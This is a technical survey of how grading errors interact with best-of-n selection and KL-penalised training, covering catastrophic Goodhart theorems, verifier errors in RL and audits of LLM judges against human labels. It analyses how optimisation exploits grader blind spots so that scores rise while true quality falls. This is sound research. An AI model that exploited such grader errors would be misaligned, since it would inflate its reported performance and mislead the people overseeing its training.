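Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues makes the heavy-tailed case exact. It assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. It also assumes that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is huge, the cause is almost always one extreme error rather than two fairly large ones. Finally, the tail of V must be sufficiently lighter than the tail of X, meaning that for some p > 1,

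tᵖ · Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]. The strictest selection gives outputs that are on average no better than unselected ones.

The proof divides outputs by quality, using a boundary h(t) that grows slowly with the threshold:

- Outputs with V below −h(t) are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than the others.
- Outputs with V between −h(t) and h(t) all have nearly the same chance of passing, because the tail of X is so flat. Selection leaves their distribution almost unchanged.
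- Outputs with V between h(t) and t − h(t) need high quality and a large error together, which is less likely than a single extreme error.
- Outputs with V above t − h(t) could pass with little help, but the tail of V is too light for them to matter.

Only the outputs in the second group count in the limit, and they look like the unselected outputs.

Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed errors. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and

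Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

then E[V | U > t] grows without limit. To see why, pick any level of quality c. An output better than c + 1 can pass with an error at least one point smaller than an output worse than c needs. As t rises, the smaller error becomes overwhelmingly more likely, and outputs worse than c disappear from the selected group. Since this holds for every c, average quality has no ceiling.

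Some light-tailed error distributions satisfy neither theorem's conditions. If the error X has Pr(X > x) = exp(−x), one extra point of quality makes an output about 2.7 times as likely to get the error it needs to pass any given threshold. If quality is standard normal, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that independent errors lead to the same three outcomes when quality is bounded, as it usually is on a benchmark. As selection gets stricter, average quality approaches its maximum if the error is normal, levels off below the maximum if the error has an exponential tail, and returns to the unselected average if the error is heavy-tailed.

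### A grader that is badly wrong on 1% of outputs

Suppose quality is standard normal and the grader is exact, except that it adds 10 points to a random 1% of outputs. Nearly all of these misgraded outputs get higher grades than the rest. The top 10% by grade therefore contains the misgraded 1%, whose quality averages 0, and the best of the other outputs, whose quality averages 1.80, for an overall average of 1.62. The top 1% consists almost entirely of misgraded outputs.

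| Share of outputs kept | Average grade | Average true quality | Average true quality with an exact grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 2.62 | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Top 5% | 3.72 | 1.72 | 2.06 |
| Top 2% | 6.33 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| Top 1% | 10.0 | About 0 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 11.75 | 1.75 | 3.37 |

A developer who kept the top 1% of outputs by grade instead of the top 5% would see the average grade nearly triple while the average quality fell to that of a random output. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) shows a similar effect in economics, where a stricter cutoff on noisy but unbiased assessments can lower the average value of what passes. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* extends the result to exponential and Pareto distributions.

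Quality recovers in the last row because every output kept now has the same 10-point bonus, so the grade ranks them correctly again. The error never exceeds 10, so an output graded above t has quality above t − 10, and average quality eventually grows without bound as t rises. This does not help a developer who stops at the top 1%. If the errors came in many sizes, each far larger and rarer than the last, the fall and recovery could repeat forever. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix on the same model, notes that average quality may then not approach any limit. The condition in Theorem 6 rules out such jumps.

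A grader with normal errors of the same variance produces scores with the same correlation with true quality over all outputs, 0.71. The top 10% of outputs by its scores have an average quality of 1.24, and the top 1% have an average of 1.89. The grader with rare errors is therefore better for keeping the top 10% but useless for keeping the top 1%, a difference that the correlation doesn't show.

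### When the error depends on quality

If error and quality are independent, selected outputs are, on average, at least as good as randomly chosen ones. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. Among outputs with the same error x, selecting grades of at least t keeps those with quality V ≥ t − x, and their average quality is at least the average for all outputs. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall.

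Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real grading errors are probably not independent of quality. They show by counterexample that a weaker assumption, that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, is not enough. In the counterexample, quality V is again standard normal, and the grader is exact for outputs with V below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4.

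Error does not raise the grade of an excellent output here, so such an output can reach a grade of 10 only if its quality is 10, which happens about once in 10²³ outputs. A mediocre output can reach the same grade through an error of about five standard deviations, which is rare but vastly more likely. Almost all very high grades therefore go to mediocre outputs.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as 0, but it is 1. Among the mediocre outputs, those with quality near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold, and when errors are normally distributed, that advantage grows as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 10, average quality is about 0.57; it would be about 2.1 if the grader made errors of the same size on all outputs. The example gives the intended result if the grader is instead unreliable only for outputs with quality between −1 and 0. The limit is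 then 0, so extreme selection gains nothing. If the grader is unreliable only between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, and extreme selection is worse than picking outputs at random.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded quality and normal errors whose variance depends on quality. If the variance is largest at a single level of quality, extreme selection yields outputs of that quality, whether high or low. They also simulated graders that were noisiest on the worst outputs. Within 512 samples per prompt, quality fell significantly from its peak in four of the six settings, and in the worst it ended below random selection. In one of those four settings, the grader ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

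Strict selection can lower quality even when the grading error has the same variance at every level of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct such an error, with mean zero and a slightly heavier tail for worse outputs. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected outputs falls without limit. This requires outputs that can be arbitrarily bad, which a score between 0 and 1 rules out, but the example shows that an error's mean and variance are a poor guide to the effects of extreme selection.

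### Weak, strong and benign cases

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang formalize this using the correlation between grade and quality among the highest-graded outputs. They call the law weak if that correlation approaches zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm.

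Majka and El-Mhamdi define the cases mainly by what happens to average quality. In their benign case, the correlation approaches zero but quality still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, quality stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The same grader can therefore count as "strong" in the 2024 paper and "weak" in the 2025 paper.

| Quality and error | Average quality as selection gets stricter | Term in 2024 | Term in 2025 |
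|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Grows without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform quality, independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform quality, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Error with a heavier tail for worse outputs | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

Average quality can level off at a high value if errors are small. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, average quality stops rising at 0.90. If the mean error is 1, it stops at 0.58, barely above the average of 0.5 without selection.

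The correlation can turn negative even when error and quality are independent, because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a lot, and by more the higher the threshold. Suppose the error X has Pr(X > x) proportional to 1/x³, and outputs are selected if their grade is at least 5. An output of quality 0 needs an error of at least 5, and those selected have an average grade of 7.5. An output of quality 1 needs an error of at least 4, and those selected have an average grade of 7, so the worse outputs in the selected group have higher grades on average.

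El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case. They suggest keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the outputs, where ρ is the correlation between grade and quality over all outputs. With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. The rule does not hold for other kinds of error. In the example with 1% of outputs misgraded, it would require keeping at least 99% of outputs, although quality improves until only about the top 5% are kept.

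They also calculated average quality numerically for uniform quality and a log-normal error, and found that it rose, fell and rose again to a higher level. They could not prove this and warn that the numbers may be unreliable. The theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that quality eventually returns to the average for log-normal errors, so a second rise could not last.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's own strong case has a surprising feature. True quality has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest for the worst outputs. Average quality above a threshold m is then approximately

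E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. Quality falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, average quality is about one ten-thousandth if b = 3 and one millionth if b = 4.

The same threshold is stricter with the lighter tail, which is why this result seems to contradict the idea that light tails are safer. A threshold of 100 keeps one output in 10,000 with the heavier tail and one in a million with the lighter tail. In this model, the average quality of the selected outputs is approximately equal to the share kept, whatever the value of b, so the two tails give about the same average quality when the same share is kept.

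*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) shows that this distinction matters for noise in general. If the share kept is fixed, scaling up the errors never improves the selected group, whatever the relationship between error and quality. If the threshold is fixed, larger errors can raise the average quality of what passes, because the share that passes also changes. For independent normal errors, this happens only when the threshold is so low that an exact grader would pass more than about 80% of outputs. Best-of-n selection keeps one answer in n regardless of the grades, so a fair comparison of graders for it should hold the share fixed.

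### Moderate selection and capped grades

Limit theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises without bound, but developers use a finite threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, quality may start to decline only well above that threshold. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with errors from Student's t-distribution, which is heavy-tailed for any number of degrees of freedom but looks almost normal when that number is large. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell within 512 samples. With 30, quality was still rising at 512 samples, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the average.

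A flaw in the grader can also stay hidden until selection is strict enough to reach it. Suppose two graders lead to outputs of the same average quality at every rank except in the top share δ of grades. Gui and colleagues prove that the results of best-of-n with the two graders can differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

of the full range of quality. If δ is one in a thousand, the limit is 1.6% of the range for the best of 16 answers and 63% for the best of 1,000. A test with 16 answers per question is therefore weak evidence about what happens with 1,000. Such flaws also seem uncommon at moderate selection: among 65 combinations of reward model and task, Gui and colleagues found six in which the top eighth of answers was worse than average, all of them in code generation.

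When grades are capped, the result of extreme selection depends on the quality of the outputs that receive the highest grade. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works this out for a pass-or-fail grader when the system submits a random answer from those that pass. If a fraction θ of a model's answers to a question are correct, the chance of submitting a correct one approaches

θq₁/(θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀))

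as the number of samples grows. With the sensitivity q₁ = 0.9 and specificity q₀ = 0.7 of the earlier example, selection can raise accuracy from 50% to 75% on a question that the model gets right half the time. On a harder question that it gets right 10% of the time, the limit is 25%. More samples make it likelier that at least one answer passes but do not make the passing answers any more accurate.

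For a rubric with many possible scores, Iyengar shows that the accuracy of best-of-n approaches that of the answers in the highest score band that occurs. Suppose again that 1% of answers are worthless but get full marks. If another 4% are excellent and also get full marks, best-of-n with a very large n picks an excellent answer 80% of the time. If the excellent answers instead score 0.98 because of a minor omission, it picks a worthless answer nearly every time.

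## Theory of the KL penalty under grading error

Training with a KL penalty maximises E[U] − β · D(π‖π₀), the average grade minus β times the divergence from the base model. If training could reach any distribution of outputs, the best one would be

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the base model's average of exp(U/β), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimised model produces the same outputs as the base model, in different proportions. Each extra β of grade multiplies an output's relative frequency by e, or about 2.7, so a small β favours high grades strongly and a large β hardly at all.

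To check that no other distribution does better, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β · D(π‖π*)

A divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*. The same identity limits the average grade of any model π, optimised or not:

E[U] under π ≤ β · D(π‖π₀) + β ln Z

This holds for every positive β, and also with true quality in place of the grade.

### Independent normal errors

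The case for the penalty rests on what the reweighting does to quality. At the optimum, the density of V is proportional to

p(v) · exp(v/β) · m(v)

where p(v) is its density under the base model and m(v) is the average of exp(X/β) among outputs of quality v. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a factor like m(v) for a grade that mixes true quality with a spurious component. If error is independent of quality, m(v) is the same for every v and cancels. The optimised model then has exactly the quality it would have had with a perfect grader and the same β, and lowering β always raises it.

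Error still reduces the true gain at a given divergence, because part of the divergence goes into raising X. Suppose V and X are normal with mean 0 and variances 1 and s², respectively. Reweighting moves the mean of V to 1/β and the mean of X to s²/β, and leaves both variances unchanged. The divergence is (1 + s²)/(2β²), which is 2 nats when the variances are equal and β is 0.71. The true gain is then 1.41, half the reported gain of 2.83. A perfect grader would produce a true gain of 2.00 at the same divergence.

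No training method could get a higher average grade at that distance. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the base model's grades have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², the average grade can rise by at most

√(2σ² · D)

which is 2.83 here, since the grade has variance 2. Best-of-n comes close. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two outputs have the same grade, so the best of 19 answers is also about 2 nats from the base model, with a reported gain of 2.61 and a true gain of 1.30. Mroueh also bounds the true gain by the reported gain minus a term for the grader's overestimation. In this example the bound is 2.12, well above the actual 1.41.

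### Why heavy-tailed error defeats the penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P whose mean exceeds M and whose divergence from Q is below ε. To construct P, they first subtract a constant so that Q has mean zero, define T(t) as the probability under Q of exceeding t, and choose a number c larger than the target.

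1. Choose a threshold t above c and raise the probability of exceeding it from T(t) to c/t. Scale up all values above t by one common factor, and scale down all values below t by another.
2. This moves a probability of c/t − T(t) from values that average less than zero to values above t. The mean therefore rises by more than t · (c/t − T(t)) = c − t · T(t). Because Q has a finite mean, t · T(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, so the mean of P eventually exceeds the target.
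3. The ratio of P to Q is constant on each side of t, so the divergence has only two terms:

   D(P‖Q) = (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − T(t))] + (c/t) · ln[(c/t)/T(t)]

The first term goes to zero. The second is less than (c/t) · ln(1/T(t)), because c/t is below 1. A heavy tail means that, for any a > 0, T(t) is greater than exp(−at) once t is large enough. Then ln(1/T(t)) is less than at, and the second term is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the second term also goes to zero, and so does the divergence.

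Only the last step requires the error to be heavy-tailed. With the light-tailed error Pr(X > x) = exp(−x), the second term approaches c instead of zero, so raising the mean by 20 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The smallest KL divergence that gives the same increase is 17 nats.

If the error X has a Pareto distribution with Pr(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1, values above a threshold t average 2t. Raising the probability of exceeding t to 10/t therefore adds about 20 to the mean grade, whatever the threshold.

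| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t, before | After | Rise in average grade | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | About 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | About 20 | 0.00015 |

When the grade is heavy-tailed, a larger β doesn't help, because the normalising constant Z is infinite at every β and the penalised objective therefore has no optimum π*. With β = 100, for example, shifting 1% of outputs to grades above one million adds 20,000 to the average grade, and the penalty subtracts only 22.

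A high ceiling on grades makes little difference. If no error could exceed 10,000, the shift at t = 1,000 would still add about 18 points with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example, with a lighter but still heavy tail. A selector picks the largest of n values with probability c/ln n and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, its KL divergence from random choice stays near c nats, while the average value it selects grows without limit. The paper also shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which is related to KL divergence, would limit the inflation.

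### True quality and language models

Theorem 1 concerns only the grade. Under Theorem 2, if V is light-tailed, a limit on divergence also limits average quality, which returns to the base model's average as divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues argue this using the fact that exponential reweighting raises a mean by a given amount with the least divergence. It also follows from the inequality for E[U] with V in place of U. For ordinary light-tailed distributions, the right-hand side is finite once β is large enough, and letting β grow as D shrinks lowers it to the base average.

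For standard normal quality, average quality can differ from the base model's by at most √(2D) in either direction. In the Pareto example, this limit is 0.41 at t = 1,000 and 0.02 at t = 1,000,000, while the average grade rises by 20 in both cases. This is catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty. If quality is itself heavy-tailed, Theorem 2 doesn't apply, and average quality can take almost any value even when the divergence is small.

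Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which choose one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than choosing a grade directly. The theorem requires that each token simply extends the text and that the grade depends only on the finished text. Language models satisfy both conditions. The construction multiplies the probability of every finished text by one factor if its grade exceeds t and by another if it does not. Relative probabilities among texts with the same grade do not change, so the divergence between the original and modified models over whole texts equals the divergence between their grade distributions. Theorem 1 shows that this divergence can be made as small as desired.

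The next-token probabilities that produce this reweighted distribution are its conditional probabilities, so a token becomes more likely in proportion to how much it raises the chance that the finished text scores above t. The divergence over a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a penalty that averages over tokens is no larger than that sum.

### Whether training would find such a model

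Theorems 1 and 3 prove that these low-divergence models with huge grades exist. Kwa and colleagues caution that training will not necessarily produce one, because many other kinds of model also score well. They think grade and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case quality could grow too.

The largest grading errors may be too rare for training to find. Ten million outputs sampled from the Pareto example at the start of training would include about ten errors above 1,000 and almost certainly none above one million. Training can reinforce only the outputs it samples, unless the model generalises from smaller errors to larger ones.

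*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post that presents an earlier version of the theorems, notes that such a model, if training did find it, would match the base model nearly all of the time. A commenter replied that grades extreme enough to shape training despite being so rare should be easy to spot as outliers. Both points apply to a benchmark. With t = 1,000,000, a test of 1,000 questions would miss the extreme outputs 99% of the time and show no gain. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single extreme answer would typically add around 2,000 points to the average, a gain too large to mistake for real progress.

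Kwa and colleagues expect problems in some common set-ups, including a fixed cap on divergence and a β that the developer adjusts to hold divergence at a target. They imagine a model that can change the quality of its ordinary answers and the frequency and severity of its extreme errors. Under a fixed cap, the model can make these errors more severe only by making them rarer or lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. Once the average grade is large, lowering quality reduces that grade by only a small fraction, so they expect quality to end up near the base model's.

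A ceiling on grades has to apply to each answer's grade before averaging. If a developer instead passes the average grade through a bounded function, rare outputs with extreme grades still push that average to the ceiling, and the KL penalty then favours whichever model reaches it with the least divergence.

### Light tails are not enough

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which X and V are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit. It states that average quality at the optimum then grows without limit as β falls to zero. Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that error must also be independent of quality, but the formal statement omits this condition.

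The theorem is false without this condition. In the earlier example, the errors are normal and negatively correlated with quality, with an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5. Reweighting by exp(U/β) then changes average quality by (1 − 1.5)/β, which is negative for every β and becomes more negative as the penalty weakens. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the average grade rises by 2.83 and average quality falls by 0.71.

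The short proof in the appendix also has a gap. It splits outputs at the median grade and replaces the average quality of the upper half with the overall average, which is no higher. It then lets β fall to zero and treats the overall average as infinite, which is the result to be proved.

Independence allows a sound proof that average quality has no upper bound, similar to the proof for strict selection with very light-tailed errors. Because m(v) cancels, one extra point of quality multiplies an output's relative frequency by exp(1/β), which grows without limit as β falls.

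This argument requires exp(V/β) and exp(X/β) to have finite averages for every β, which holds for normal distributions but not for all light-tailed ones. If quality is standard normal and the error satisfies Pr(X > x) = exp(−x), the optimum exists only for β above 1, where average quality is 1/β. At β = 1.1, the optimal model's KL divergence from the base model is 8.0 nats, and its average grade is 10.9 higher but its average quality only 0.91 higher. As β approaches 1, the average grade goes to infinity and average quality approaches 1. Average quality also approaches 1 under increasingly strict selection with the same error.

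Dependence between error and quality matters more as the penalty weakens. If errors are normal with mean zero and a variance s²(v) that depends on quality, m(v) equals exp(s²(v)/(2β²)). As β shrinks, this exponent grows like 1/β², while the exponent in the reward for quality, exp(v/β), grows only like 1/β. With a small enough β, the optimised model therefore concentrates on the quality level where the grader's errors vary most, as strict selection does. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why overoptimisation occurs with reward models whose tails appear to be light.

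### Grades with a ceiling

When grades lie between 0 and 1, as on most benchmarks, a result called Pinsker's inequality bounds the rise in the average grade by

√(D/2)

for any model at divergence D. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies the same inequality to grading error itself: the average gap between grade and quality can widen by at most M√(D/2), where M is the width of the range of possible errors. At 2 nats the bound equals the whole range, so beyond that distance it says nothing. It is weak well before then. Best-of-4 sampling has a divergence of up to 0.64 nats, at which a grader that errs only upwards could inflate the score by as much as 56 points according to the bound. To guarantee that inflation stays below one point, divergence would have to stay below 0.0002 nats. Wahi adds that the bound limits only new disagreement between grade and quality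 and doesn't guarantee that the task performance improves.

Pinsker's inequality gives a worst-case bound, but a grader's blind spot can still cause substantial harm at a small divergence. Raising the share of wrongly accepted outputs from 1% to 20% requires a divergence of only about 0.43 nats, and raising it to 5% requires 0.04. Suppose again that 1% of a base model's answers are worthless but get full marks, and that the rest are correctly graded 0.6. The KL-penalised optimum is then as follows.

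| β | Worthless answers | KL divergence (nats) | Average grade | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.12 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 4.3 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

True quality is lower than the base model's in all the other rows. No moderate penalty lets the grade and true quality rise together, because the only answers that score above average are worthless. The best setting here is an infinite β, meaning no training.

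The KL penalty protects far better against errors that the base model rarely makes than against common ones. Worthless answers become the majority when β falls below roughly their grade advantage divided by ln(1/q), where q is their share under the base model. With an advantage of 0.4, this threshold is 0.087 if q is 1% and 0.029 if q is one in a million. At β = 0.05, a one-in-a-million flaw would still affect only 0.3% of answers. A cap on KL divergence gives less protection than this suggests, since a model 2 nats from the base model could produce the same flaw in up to 18% of its answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) similarly conclude in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a KL bound guarantees few wrongly accepted answers only if both the bound and the base model's share of such answers are small.

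*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a bound that takes the location of the errors into account. Let the loss be the shortfall in true quality, net of the KL penalty, from optimising the grade instead of true quality. Then

loss ≤ C · Var(X)/(2β)

where the variance is over some sample of outputs. C is the largest factor by which any output is more common in the optimised models than in that sample, counting the models for every blend of the grade and true quality. In the table's example with β = 0.12 and a sample from the base model, the error variance is only 0.0099, but worthless answers become 22 times as common. The bound is 0.91 and the actual loss 0.19. A small average error is therefore little comfort if optimisation makes the misgraded outputs much more common.

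### Pass-or-fail grades

When a grader only accepts or rejects, reweighting multiplies the frequency of every accepted answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before normalization, so the proportion of wrong answers among the accepted ones doesn't change. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. As β falls to zero, the score rises from 60% to 100% and true accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, which is also the limit under selection. Accuracy never falls as β decreases, but only 25 points of the 40-point reported gain are real. At the limit, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.51 nats.

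Actual training is less orderly, because each update to a model's parameters changes the probabilities of many answers at once. Moya and colleagues study this for a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of a model's answers and a quarter of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 63% but the wrong share of accepted answers to 30%, only 44% are correct. In general, correctness falls while the score rises whenever

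p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

where p is the share of answers accepted and q is the share of those that are wrong.

Two mechanisms can increase q. The first, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is that an update that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may also make wrong but accepted answers more likely relative to correct ones, for instance because both kinds of accepted answer share a format. The second is a feedback loop in which the more wrong answers there are among the accepted ones, the more they contribute to the next update. Leakage can also work in the opposite direction and reduce q, so q does not always grow.

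They also prove that no correction based only on the model and the grader's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without losing correct ones. Two cases could have identical verdicts, but with the correct and wrong answers among those accepted swapped. Every quantity in training, including the KL penalty, would be the same in both, so a correction that removes wrong answers in one would remove correct answers in the other. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information about correctness, such as human labels.

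### Errors among the highest grades

Because reweighting is exponential in the grade, errors at different grades do not matter equally. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) makes this precise for a grader that puts answers in the wrong order. It measures an answer's true quality by its rank among the base model's answers, scaled from 0 to 1, so average quality equals the win rate against the base model. The grader is a function f that reshuffles these ranks without changing the overall distribution of grades.

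Their Theorem 1 has two parts. The KL divergence at the optimum depends only on β, not on f, so a good grader and a bad one move the model equally far. The win rate is

∫ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

with u running from 0 to 1, where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with grade u. At β = 0.1, an answer with the top grade counts about 22,000 times as much as one with the bottom grade.

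The table applies the formula to four graders. The second and third rank half of the answers in reverse order and the other half correctly. The fourth gives the worst 1% of answers the highest grades and ranks the rest correctly.

| KL divergence (nats) | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Worst 1% on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 79% | 78% | 63% | 76% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 81% |
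| 2.00 | 95% | 95% | 55% | 78% |
| 3.61 | 99% | 99% | 51% | 37% |

Reversing the order of the worst half of answers barely changes the win rate, but if the best half is reversed, the win rate never rises more than slightly above its value at 0.58 nats and then falls back towards the base model's 50%. Zhang and colleagues plot similar curves and find that a grader can be useful even if it misjudges most answers. A grader that ranks only the best 10% correctly approaches the ideal curve at moderate divergence, and one that ranks the best 40% correctly is near-optimal even in the worst case. With the best 10% in order and the rest reversed, the formula gives a win rate of 64% at 1.3 nats, 84% at 2.0 and 96% at 2.7.

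Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy in the "high-reward region" determines the outcome. This must mean the region of high grades, not high quality, because the fourth grader in the table ranks excellent answers perfectly and misjudges only the worst 1%, yet produces the lowest win rate. In their curves for errors on bad answers, those answers swap ranks only with each other and never get a high grade. The theorem also excludes random noise, since it assumes that answers of equal quality always get the same grade.

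Their experiments test whether grading that better distinguishes between strong answers improves training. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini used it to grade the answers of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open-weight model, during reinforcement learning. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two sample answers and added criteria that separated them. The samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro ("great" answers), the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ("good" answers) or a diverse set of strong models. GPT-4.1 then judged the trained model's answers against those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

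| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The accuracy columns show how often the rubric favored the same answer as GPT-4.1, with ties counted as errors. Compared with one good pair, one great pair produced a rubric that was more accurate on strong answers and slightly less accurate on weak ones, and the model trained with it won more often in both fields, as the theory predicts. The results don't fully match the theory, because four diverse pairs gave the highest win rates without the highest accuracy on strong answers.

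Models trained on the most refined rubrics also scored higher on professional benchmarks than those trained on the initial rubrics, with 0.351 versus 0.300 on HealthBench and 0.302 versus 0.269 on the finance part of PRBench. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Refinement with several diverse pairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so these win rates measure agreement with one model's preferences and would still reflect any errors that GPT-4.1 consistently misses as a judge.

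## Audits of graders against human labels

Researchers audit a grader by having it mark outputs that people have already marked and counting the differences. Benchmark makers usually publish the result as a single agreement figure. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, compares Claude Opus 4.7 with two annotators. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, checks GPT-5-Nano against the human labels in two public datasets. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) does the same for GPT-4.1 on two sets of open-ended answers scored from 1 to 5.

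| Grader and dataset | Verdict | Outputs with human labels | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, RAG-Safety-Bench | Matches a known unsafe answer or not | 100 | 95–96% agreement, kappa 0.90–0.92 |
| GPT-5-Nano, PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe or unsafe | 16,422 | 91.9% agreement, kappa 0.84 |
| GPT-5-Nano, WildGuardMix | Safe or unsafe | 11,708 | 93.0% agreement, kappa 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1, BiGGen Bench | 1 to 5 | 2,780 | Correlation 0.64 |
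| GPT-4.1, FLASK | 1 to 5 | 2,001 | Correlation 0.68 |

GPT-5-Nano's labels matched human labels slightly more often on WildGuardMix than on PKU-SafeRLHF, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower on WildGuardMix. The figures imply chance agreement of about 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 70% on WildGuardMix, where one label is much more common than the other.

A sample of 100 is also small. If a grader matches an annotator on 95 of 100 answers, its true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 returned no label for another 5% of the 6,920 answers it was given to grade, and the benchmark counted these as "false". If one model's answers lead to more missing labels than another's, part of the difference between their scores comes from those missing labels.

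Agreement between two model graders is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement with people. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, used two model graders to mark each answer. The researchers reviewed 100 random cases in which the graders agreed and changed 10 labels, all from a pass to sycophancy. They also reviewed all 530 disagreements and labelled 520 as sycophancy. Both graders were too lenient on the same kind of answer, so adding a similar grader would not have helped much.

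### What an overall correlation hides

A grader's scores can correlate with reference scores even when the grader is poor at choosing between answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The answers came from closely related Llama models. Landesberg compared the grades with reference scores that came with the dataset, not with new human labels, and found a correlation of 0.47. But picking the highest-graded answer captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice possible with perfect picking. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

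Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 between GPT-5's grades and the reference scores comes from differences between prompts, because some prompts get better answers from every model. These differences account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A grader that only detected which prompts get good answers would correlate with the reference scores but be useless for best-of-n, which chooses among answers to the same prompt. After subtracting each prompt's average, Landesberg found a correlation of 0.27. This within-prompt agreement contributes only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47 because so little of the variance lies within prompts.

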